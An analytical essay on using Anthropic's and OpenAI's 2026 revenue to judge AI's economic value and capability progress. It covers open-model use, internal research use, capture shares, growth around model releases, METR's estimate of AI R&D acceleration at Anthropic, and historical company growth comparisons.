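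Counting open models changes the growth rate only if their share changes. On the gateway, adding open-model spending to closed-model spending would have raised growth between April and August by about 12%. If the whole market had shifted at that pace for a year, the combined growth rate of 6x would become about 8x. Valuing open-model use at closed-model prices would make it 46x, so using the wrong price can badly distort a trend.

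A forecaster who ignores the use of open models could underestimate the chance of short timelines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives short timelines a 20% chance and then sees developer revenue go flat. If flat revenue had a 10% chance under short timelines and a 50% chance otherwise, the forecaster should lower the estimate to about 5%. But if customers could be moving to open models, flat revenue is more likely in either case. If the chances are 30% and 60%, the forecaster should lower the estimate only to about 11%.

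The omission matters much less to someone using revenue to judge the best models, because open models mostly match what closed models could do some months earlier.

### AI that speeds up its developer's own research

Anthropic bills a bank when the bank's engineers use Claude to write code. If Anthropic's own engineers use it, the company bears the cost and earns money later only if the work leads to a better product.

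This internal use may still matter most for timelines. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and can speed up the research again. Researchers can try to measure this acceleration directly, but it won't appear in current sales.

Internal use can even reduce revenue. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When chips are scarce, giving more of them to researchers leaves fewer to serve customers. At Erdil's figure of roughly $10,000 of revenue a year per H100, moving 100,000 H100s from customers to internal research would cut annual revenue by about $1 billion. A developer would accept that loss if it expected the research to be worth more. Sales growth could then slow because the chips were being used to speed up research, and a forecaster who looked only at revenue would wrongly push their timeline later.

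Pricing the internal tokens doesn't solve this, because market prices can greatly understate the value of internal use. Suppose 1,000 researchers each use 10 billion tokens a month. At $1 per million, close to the average price that Begeek gives for Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenRouter, those tokens would cost $120 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate. If they helped the company release a model three months sooner, and that model brought in an extra $40 billion a year, the gain would be $10 billion. Applying closed-model prices to open-model use has the opposite problem, because it overstates the value.

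Internal use would matter less if research were limited mainly by chips for experiments, because faster coding would then save little time. It would also matter less if developers sold their best models soon after building them, because customers' use would show within months what the models could do. Anyone forecasting when AI will transform the whole economy still has to allow for the time AI takes to spread beyond the developer.

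Forecasters can also use hidden research gains to explain away any disappointing revenue figure. They should have separate evidence for those gains, such as a rising share of a developer's computing power going to its own use of its models.

### Google's models inside Google's products

Epoch AI's revenue estimates for 2023 and 2024 leave out the value of Google's AI search summaries and other internal uses. Epoch noted that for Google DeepMind, Google's AI developer, this value might be much larger than sales to outside customers. Google DeepMind reported £1.5 billion of revenue for 2023, but other parts of its corporate group paid this for research, so it doesn't show what an outside customer would have paid.

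Token counts give a rough idea of how large this use is. In May 2026, Google processed about 2,400 trillion tokens a month outside its API. V4 Flash launched at 14 cents per million tokens read, according to Host Hunters, and at that price Google's tokens would cost about $4 billion a year. Google already earns subscription revenue from some of them. The unrequested search summaries could be worth less than this price, or much more if they keep people using Google and seeing its advertisements. To measure their value, Google would have to withhold the summaries from some users and compare the advertising revenue.

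Leaving out Google's internal use could make short timelines look less likely if Google pulled ahead while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales slowed. But search summaries are mainly evidence that Google can reach many people with AI, so leaving them out matters little for forecasting when AI will be able to do most jobs. Leaving out internal use would matter far more if Google's models took over work that its staff now do, because Google would benefit through lower costs, which don't appear in revenue data.

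## Judge what the revenue says about value created

A publisher that pays Anthropic $100 to have Claude index a book presumably expects the index to be worth at least $100. If every buyer reasons this way, the $131 billion a year that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic is a lower bound on the value they expect to receive.

The total should be higher, because many buyers would have paid more than the price. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, even when the buyer is a company. If the publisher would otherwise have paid a freelance indexer $600, its surplus is $500 and Anthropic's capture share is 17%. In general,

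$$\text{value} = \text{revenue} + \text{consumer surplus} = \frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{capture share}}$$

Competition shifts value from sellers to buyers. If a rival offers an equally good index for $40 and Anthropic matches it, Anthropic's revenue falls by 60% while the publisher still gets something worth $600.

### How much of the value sellers keep

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. In his model, an innovation lowers the cost of making a product from $C_0$ to $C_1$, and the innovator charges

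$$P_1 = C_1 + \alpha\,(C_0 - C_1)$$

where α is the share of the saving that the innovator keeps as profit beyond a normal return. Nordhaus estimated α from how profit margins moved with productivity growth, and got about 7%. He assumed that imitation and newer products erode this share by 20% a year. Over an innovation's whole life, innovators then keep about 2.2% of the benefit to society, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his estimates.

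A forecaster shouldn't simply divide AI revenue by 2%, because Nordhaus measured profit and most revenue goes on costs. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so on a strict reading it captured nothing, although customers paid it $33 billion. To convert his share *s* into a share of revenue, let *m* be above-normal profit as a fraction of revenue:

$$\text{capture share} = \frac{s}{s + m(1-s)}$$

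Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was about 15% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If that whole margin were above-normal profit, Nordhaus's 2.2% would correspond to a capture share of 13%. The capture share would be as low as 2% only if the seller had no costs.

AI developers may also keep a larger or smaller share of the value they create than the average innovator. Nordhaus expected internet companies to keep little, because imitators could enter easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. He pointed out that imitating the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once required many scholars and editors, but by 2004 readers could find free encyclopedias online. Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months, put similar pressure on AI developers.

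But every answer from a model uses computing power, so nobody can give answers away as cheaply as encyclopedia articles. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and the 2026 chip shortage helped them keep prices up. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last. An AI developer's lead works a little like a very short patent, so its capture share is probably high for its newest model and much lower for anything a competitor can match.

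### When buyers pay more than they get

The lower bound applies to the benefit buyers expect, and they can be wrong. Some buyers knowingly take that risk. For example, an insurer might spend $200,000 trying Claude on ten kinds of claim and find that it works on one. That can be a sensible bet, but most of the money went to learning what doesn't work.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 56% of organisations using AI had not got past experiments or pilots. But Anthropic's retention rate of about 900% suggests that many trials lead to regular use. Larger customers are also finding more than one use for Claude. Financial Express reports that among customers that had spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, more than half used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its apps in the third quarter, up from about 30% at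 the end of 2025.

Even so, most of this spending is too new to have been through an annual budget review. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 8% of its revenue a year later, so at least 92% of the later figure was spending added during that year. Some finance directors may decide in 2027 that their companies bought too much.

Buyers have overestimated AI's effect on the size of their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Companies that bought AI to cut their wage bill may therefore have saved less than they expected, though some will have used the time AI saved to get more work done.

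Employers that mandate AI use can also pay for use that doesn't benefit them. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that found AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. An employer that bought everyone the same tool would have paid for a lot of use by less experienced programmers with no measurable gain. These data predate most coding agents, so less experienced programmers may benefit more now.

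Other purchases are worth the price to the buyer but not to society. Suppose two mattress shops each spend $10,000 on AI-written advertising, and each wins back the customers it would have lost to the other. Neither can stop without losing customers, but together they have spent $20,000 to sell the same number of mattresses. Respondents to McKinsey's survey most often attributed revenue gains to AI in marketing and sales, where some of the gain probably came from competitors.

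Replacing existing software can have a similar effect. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents. If a clinic spends $10,000 on tokens to avoid a $50,000 licence, it saves $40,000. But the software company could have supplied another copy for almost nothing, so society has spent $10,000 duplicating software that already existed. The money isn't necessarily wasted, because the clinic's version may suit its staff better and the threat of losing customers may push licence prices down.

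AI use can also burden people who never agreed to it. A job applicant with a $20 subscription can send 400 applications in an evening, and employers then spend hours sorting through them. The subscription may be well worth $20 to the applicant even if the total effect is negative.

Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months. Some of this probably paid for distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's answers. A developer that distils Claude may get far more value than it pays for, so this revenue can still be a lower bound on the value to the buyer. But the revenue may not last, because Anthropic is trying to limit the practice, according to Asianet Newsable, which also reports that the company's amended filing gave no further detail about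 the effect on revenue. Losing all the forbidden use would reduce Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate to between $75 billion and $77 billion.

Trial budgets and mistaken expectations are the exceptions most likely to affect a large part of current revenue, and they should shrink as buyers learn what works. Buyers can keep spending indefinitely to keep up with competitors, so revenue that lasts for years is better evidence that buyers benefit than that society does.

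### Evidence on buyers' returns

Surveys are one way to find out whether buyers got what they paid for. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of these, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same as a year earlier. The share who said that AI accounted for at least 5% of EBIT and had delivered "significant" value was also unchanged, at 6%. Yet the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots had risen from 27% to 40%.

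Individuals were much more positive, with 80% saying AI had improved their own productivity. This complicates Schubert's argument that people who use AI every day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value. An accountant can be right that AI saves her two hours on a report, even if her employer gains nothing because the report then waits two days for a signature.

The 37% figure leaves open whether the other 63% wasted their money. If a company with $100 million of operating profit spends $1 million on AI and gets $3 million of benefit, it triples its money but raises its profit by only 2%. Its managers could easily miss that increase or credit it to something else. Many respondents also wouldn't know their employer's finances well enough to judge. The survey also came early. Anthropic earned more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the previous three quarters combined, so much of the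 spending was too recent to have affected profits. The survey is therefore weak evidence that buyers are overpaying, but it counts against the idea that most of them are already making enormous gains.

Software offers a more direct test, because researchers can count what programmers produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year would have been using AI privately.

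The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50% and their software releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people who still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how much this matters. If AI multiplies the supply of code by *x* and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

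$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This is a reason to be careful with reports such as Mint's that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Customers may benefit even less than the number of releases suggests. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and found more new apps overall but no increase in their total use in the first three months after launch. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need longer to find them; the data can't show which. The study also leaves out business software and companies' in-house tools. That is a serious gap for judging Anthropic's revenue, because most of it comes from businesses, and McKinsey's survey suggests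 that many are building their own software.

A 30% rise in releases could still easily justify the price. If a programmer costs her employer $150,000 a year, a $200 monthly subscription pays for itself once it makes her 1.6% more productive. But if her agents use $3,000 of tokens a month, they have to make her 24% more productive. So the lower bound seems to hold for ordinary subscriptions but is doubtful for the heaviest users, whose spending has grown much faster than any demonstrated growth in their finished output.

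### What $131 billion implies

The two companies' combined run-rate is $131 billion if OpenAI's is $50 billion, or $151 billion using the unreconciled $70 billion figure. Mint gives the World Bank's figure for world output in 2025 as $118 trillion, so their revenue equals 0.11% to 0.13% of it. How much value this implies depends almost entirely on the share of that value the companies capture as revenue.

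| Capture share | Implied yearly value | Compared with world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the lower bound) | $131 billion to $151 billion | 0.11% to 0.13% |
| 50% | $262 billion to $302 billion | 0.22% to 0.26% |
| 10% | $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion | 1.1% to 1.3% |
| 2% | $6.6 trillion to $7.6 trillion | 5.6% to 6.4% |

The last column shows only the relative size of the value, because world output leaves out consumer surplus. If a student would pay $500 for a subscription that costs $20, the subscription adds $20 to measured output.

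A capture share of 2% is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's survey. If AI were already worth over $6 trillion a year, mostly to businesses, more than 6% of respondents should have noticed a large effect on profit. Households and free users could be receiving some value that doesn't appear in company accounts, but probably not trillions of dollars. A share between 10% and 50% seems more plausible, though no study has measured it directly.

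Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact will reach $22.5 trillion through 2031, and that Anthropic calls this probably too low. That would average $3.75 trillion a year over the six years from 2026, which is between the 10% and 2% rows. But the estimate covers the whole AI industry and includes years when AI use should be much greater, so we can't use it to determine the current capture share.

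This leaves too much uncertainty to date the arrival of transformative AI. The 2% and 50% rows differ by a factor of 25, which equals 1.8 years of growth at 2026's rate of 6x a year, or 4.6 years if revenue only doubles annually. Two forecasters who agree on every revenue figure, future growth and how much value AI must create to count as transformative could still disagree by that many years about when it will arrive.

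Even if we knew the total value precisely, we couldn't tell from it what the AI can do. A total of $1.3 trillion a year could come from a billion people each gaining $1,300 from help with letters, homework and spreadsheets, or from AI completely taking over 13 million jobs worth $100,000 each. The second case would be much stronger evidence for short timelines.

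## Measure how quickly capability gains reach revenue

If customers took two years to start paying for a new capability, today's revenue would mostly reflect the models of 2024. The delay has varied a lot. OpenAI released its GPT-3 model in 2020, but You and Bye note that it earned only $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and raised OpenAI's annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. Revenue trailed capability by about three years, partly because ordinary people had no product they could use before ChatGPT, though the underlying model had also improved by then.

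Revenue can also come before capability, because sales pay for chips that developers order long in advance. A strong quarter can help produce a better model more than a year later, so a correlation between revenue and benchmark scores doesn't show which one drives the other. A forecaster can learn more from how revenue changes around individual releases.

### Growth before and after a release

Economists call this kind of comparison an event study. The forecaster lists the major releases, works out how fast revenue grew each month before and after each one, and subtracts:

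$$\text{change in monthly growth} = \left(\frac{R_4}{R_3}\right)^{1/m_2} - \left(\frac{R_2}{R_1}\right)^{1/m_1}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the run-rates at the start and end of a period of *m*₁ months before the release, and R₃ and R₄ are the run-rates at the start and end of a period of *m*₂ months after it.

The forecaster should choose releases by a rule, such as every model that sets a new best score on the ECI, to avoid favoring those that a surge in revenue happened to follow. Releases come so often that their effects overlap. Epoch AI lists six record-setting models (not counting reasoning models) between May 2024 and early February 2025, or about one every eight weeks. Anthropic's run-rates add a delay of about two weeks, half of the 28 days they cover.

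The table compares four Anthropic releases. The spring 2025 run-rates come from Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, and the early 2026 run-rates come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The growth rates are approximate because many reports give only the month.

| Release | Run-rate before | Monthly growth | Run-rate after | Monthly growth | Change |
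| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 and Claude Code, May 2025 | $2bn to $3bn, March to May | 22% | $3bn to $5bn, May to August | 19% | −4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $5bn to $7bn, August to October | 18% | $9bn to $30bn, end of December to early April | 45% | +27 points |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | $47bn to $65bn, May to July | 18% | $65bn to $71bn, July to September | 5% | −13 points |
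| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | $65bn to $71bn, July to September | 5% | $71bn to $81bn, October | 14% | +10 points |

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 and opened Claude Code, its coding agent, to the public, but the company's revenue growth didn't speed up. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* gives a lower run-rate for March and a higher one for July, and by those figures growth also slowed after the release. A new product starts with no revenue, so even a very fast-growing one can take months to affect a company's total.

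### Coding agents and the surge of early 2026

Opus 4.5 shows the clearest effect, after a delay of only a month or two. It came out in late November, and between October and the end of December Anthropic's run-rate grew by only 11% to 13% a month. The run-rate then jumped to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Some of the January growth may have been customers returning from holiday, since the December run-rate included Christmas week, but that can't explain a tripling of the run-rate.

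Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in early February, so the surge can't be credited to Opus 4.5 alone. But Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above METR's trend for the length of task that models complete half the time, and on or slightly below the trend for tasks they complete 80% of the time. Revenue growth more than doubled while this measure of capability rose at its usual pace. That fits Wiblin's account of agents becoming reliable enough to delegate to, and it means forecasters can't infer the speed of capability progress directly from a revenue surge.

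It is less clear how much of the new revenue came from coding. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of launch, according to Futurum Group, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts it at over $2.5 billion in early February. Claude Code therefore contributed at most about $1.5 billion of the $5 billion that Anthropic's run-rate gained from the end of December to February. Much of the rest could also have come from coding, because other companies' coding tools run on Claude. Anthropic would have to publish its revenue by type of work to settle this.

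OpenAI's revenue is a rough check on whether customers were simply switching to Claude. You and Bye put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run-rate at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $55 billion at the end of March. Subtracting Anthropic's share leaves OpenAI with about $20 billion at the start of the year and $25 billion at the end of March. So OpenAI kept growing, though it might have grown faster without competition from Claude.

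The combined run-rate grew by about 22% a month in that quarter, up from 14% a month in 2025. This increase of 8 percentage points is much smaller than the 27-point increase for Anthropic alone. Both increases are rough estimates, and You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

### Why a new model can sell well without adding revenue

Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 18% to at most 5% after it released Opus 5 in July 2026. thezvi says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast when Opus 4.7 came out in the spring, so a poor reception doesn't always stop growth. Opus 5 may also have prevented a worse quarter by keeping customers who would otherwise have left for OpenAI's new Astra model. An event study can't measure this effect, because there is no record of what would have happened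 without the release.

This is also why Anthropic's figure, that over 80% of its quarterly revenue comes from models under six months old, is weak evidence of new demand. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 a month on Opus 4.8 and moves all its work to Opus 5 when it comes out. Anthropic now earns $1,000 a month from a new model, but the firm pays no more than before.

If the 80% applies to the third quarter of 2026, new models brought in at least $13.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion over the quarter, so at least $8.2 billion of the new models' revenue wasn't growth. The 80% figure shows that customers replace models quickly. To switch, a software company that uses the API may only have to change the model's name in its code. Finding more work for a model and reorganising staff around it take much longer.

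### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

During part of the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing, METR staff worked at the company to find out whether its models were improving faster than before. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

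The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{AECI points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{AECI points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

The result was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gave 1.4x. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

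METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier, largely because of these findings.

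Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal internal Slack polls, where they estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

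Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages before the redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence, but it acknowledged the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

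Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of its conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement adds little independent support, since he was judging much of the same internal evidence and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who might welcome faster progress. METR had more freedom to disagree with the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed a public risk report from August and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration there.

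The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. It therefore supports the idea that progress can speed up, but not METR's estimate for the year after October 2025.

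### The third quarter of 2026 as a test

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, about its pace before the surge. If faster progress quickly produced faster revenue growth, growth that quarter should have been very high.

METR's estimate covers a whole year, however, so a fairer comparison uses revenue over the same period. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to nearly $7 billion in October 2025, or about 12x a year. Over the next twelve months it rose to $81 billion, again about 12x. Revenue growth therefore stayed about the same while the pace of capability progress roughly doubled. Faster progress may still have kept revenue growth from slowing, because twelvefold growth is much harder to achieve from $7 billion than from $87 million.

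METR's average also doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved during the third quarter. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, a more capable model released earlier in 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

#### Models that customers couldn't buy

Some of the progress METR measured couldn't have produced any sales. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report, whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only about the last week of the quarter. Third-quarter revenue therefore came mostly from models Anthropic had released by July.

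Still, unreleased models explain only a small part of the mismatch. In its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a 1.7x acceleration. Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Even without them, progress would have been much faster than before.

A developer may hold back a trained model for safety reasons or because it is still testing it. In late October, for example, thezvi noted that Google's Argon was still in an evaluation period. During such a delay, revenue understates what the developer can build. A developer may also postpone training. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful model because of security concerns. Postponing training delays both capability and revenue, so revenue remains a fair guide to what exists.

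Restrictions on a released model can reduce sales too. thezvi lists data-retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter. A hospital that can't let a supplier keep patients' records might have to use a less capable model instead.

#### Customers moving to OpenAI

Competition explains much more of the slowdown. OpenAI's revenue grew about 18% in the second quarter and 49% in the third, so its growth sped up while Anthropic's slowed.

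| Revenue | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth in Q2 | Growth in Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | 144% | 47% |
| OpenAI | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | 18% | 49% |
| Combined | $10.4bn | $18.3bn | $27.0bn | 75% | 48% |

Anthropic's quarterly growth rate fell by 97 percentage points, but the combined rate for Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 27. Together, the two companies added more revenue in the third quarter ($8.7 billion) than in the second ($7.8 billion). The OpenAI figures come from press reports and the companies book cloud sales differently, but neither problem is likely to reverse this pattern.

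The autumn figures also suggest that customers move to the best available model. Anthropic's run-rate rose by 14% in October, after it released Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion. This supports thezvi's October prediction that Opus 5.5 would give Anthropic a strong fourth quarter, though part of the growth may be seasonal.

#### Too few chips, or chips kept for research

Anthropic could also have sold less because it ran out of computing capacity. Its costly short-term rentals in the third quarter show that it needed more than it had booked. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists failure to secure enough computing power as a major risk.

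But Anthropic also cut its Opus prices in September. A company that can't serve all its customers normally wouldn't try to attract more, unless its new model needed less computing power. Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than three-quarters over the quarter, much faster than its revenue. Some of that increase came from higher compute prices rather than more chips, but Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail to separate the two. A shortage probably limited sales at times, but it doesn't look like the main reason growth slowed.

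Compute supply could matter more later. Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, quote a warning in the amended filing that some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips. If those suppliers lose that financing, the capacity Anthropic has ordered could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Revenue could then stall even if the models kept improving.

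Anthropic may also have used more of its chips for research. Training of the three unreleased models overlapped with the third quarter. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes a sudden shift of chips from customers to training less likely, but Anthropic's own staff could still have used many more chips to run Claude.

#### Customers who need more time

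Companies often need months or years to reorganise their work around AI. That delay spreads revenue growth over a longer period, but it doesn't explain why growth would suddenly slow in July. Budget limits might explain the slowdown, because companies that had used up their token budgets by May may have had to wait until January to buy more. If so, growth should recover in the first quarter of 2027 even without a major new model.

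The coding surge could also be running out. You and Bye compare it with the surge that followed ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. On this view, most programmers who would adopt agents quickly have already done so, and growth will stay slower until models pass another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work outside coding. The slower combined growth in the third quarter fits this explanation and the budget explanation equally well.

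#### What the test does to METR's estimate

METR could also have overestimated the acceleration. If the true figure is near 1.3x, the mismatch with revenue is much smaller. But the slow quarter is weak evidence of an overestimate, because customers moving to OpenAI could have caused most of Anthropic's slowdown regardless of how fast capabilities were improving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster was 70% confident that progress had roughly doubled. If the chance of such a slow quarter was 30% if progress had doubled and 40% if it hadn't, the forecaster should lower their confidence only to about 64%.

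A better test will come if Anthropic sells the internal models that METR saw. Opus 4.5 took a month or two to affect revenue growth, so a similar effect should appear within a quarter of their release. If the new models are widely available and Anthropic has enough chips to serve them, but the two companies' combined revenue growth still doesn't speed up, a forecaster would have a much better reason to doubt that the extra AECI points represent work that customers want done.

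## Compare the growth with earlier companies and technologies

One slow quarter is too short to show how long growth like this usually lasts. Earlier companies and technologies have longer records, but few of them grew as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to You and Bye, it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100% a year. They quote the newsletter Exponential View, which says software companies' growth typically spikes and then levels off within a year or two of finding a product customers want. The technology giants have recently grown by 20% to 30% a year.

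### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for US companies in the past fifty years that had grown as fast as OpenAI. It found four that had gone from less than $1 billion in revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. OpenAI's growth up to that point was therefore unusual but not unprecedented. Google later reached $100 billion, but the other three had not passed $40 billion.

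OpenAI was then projecting about $100 billion in revenue for 2028, up from $13 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found no company that had grown that fast from that size. The table shows the fastest cases it found, with growth converted to a yearly rate.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2025 projection) | 3 | 2.0x |
| ByteDance | 5 | 1.6x |
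| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.4x |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.3x |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.3x |
| Google | 10 | 1.3x |

The author had no comprehensive database to search, so he relied largely on answers from AI models, which he spot-checked. The table also includes only companies that reached $100 billion, so it shows how fast those companies grew but not how likely a $10 billion company is to reach $100 billion.

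Companies this large rarely double their revenue in even a single year. Apart from Nvidia, which did it twice, Epoch AI found only Gilead Sciences, which went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 on sales of a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere, which went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices jumped. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell over the next two years. Gilead's drug cured most patients, so they didn't need to buy it again. Cheniere's growth came from higher gas prices and ended when they fell. Revenue from coding agents could follow a milder version of Gilead's path if most of the programmers who want them have already bought them.

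However, more recent companies have grown faster. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* reports that Microsoft took 28 years to reach $100 billion in revenue, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 and ByteDance 6, apparently counting from the first $1 billion. Extending that trend suggests that a leading AI developer would take about four years. Inflation and economic growth explain part of the trend, because $100 billion is a smaller share of the economy than it used to be.

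### How 2026 changed the comparison

OpenAI is ahead of the projection that looked unlikely. It earned about $22 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and a fourth quarter at November's pace would bring the year to about $35 billion. That would be 2.7 times its 2025 revenue, compared with the 2.3 times it projected. Revenue would then have to multiply by about 1.7 in each of the next two years to reach $100 billion in 2028. That is still faster than ByteDance's average growth.

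Anthropic has grown much faster than any case in the table. Its revenue over the previous twelve months, summed from quarterly figures, was about $9 billion at the end of March, $20 billion at the end of June and $35 billion at the end of September. This revenue more than tripled from around $10 billion in about half a year, while Nvidia's revenue only slightly more than doubled in its best years. If Anthropic's sales stayed 23% above October's run-rate for a year, its annual revenue would reach $100 billion.

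A forecaster who relied on company base rates in 2025 would therefore have been badly wrong about 2026. But advances in the same technology drove growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they aren't two independent exceptions. The usual limits on growth didn't apply to leading AI developers at this size, though they may apply at $300 billion.

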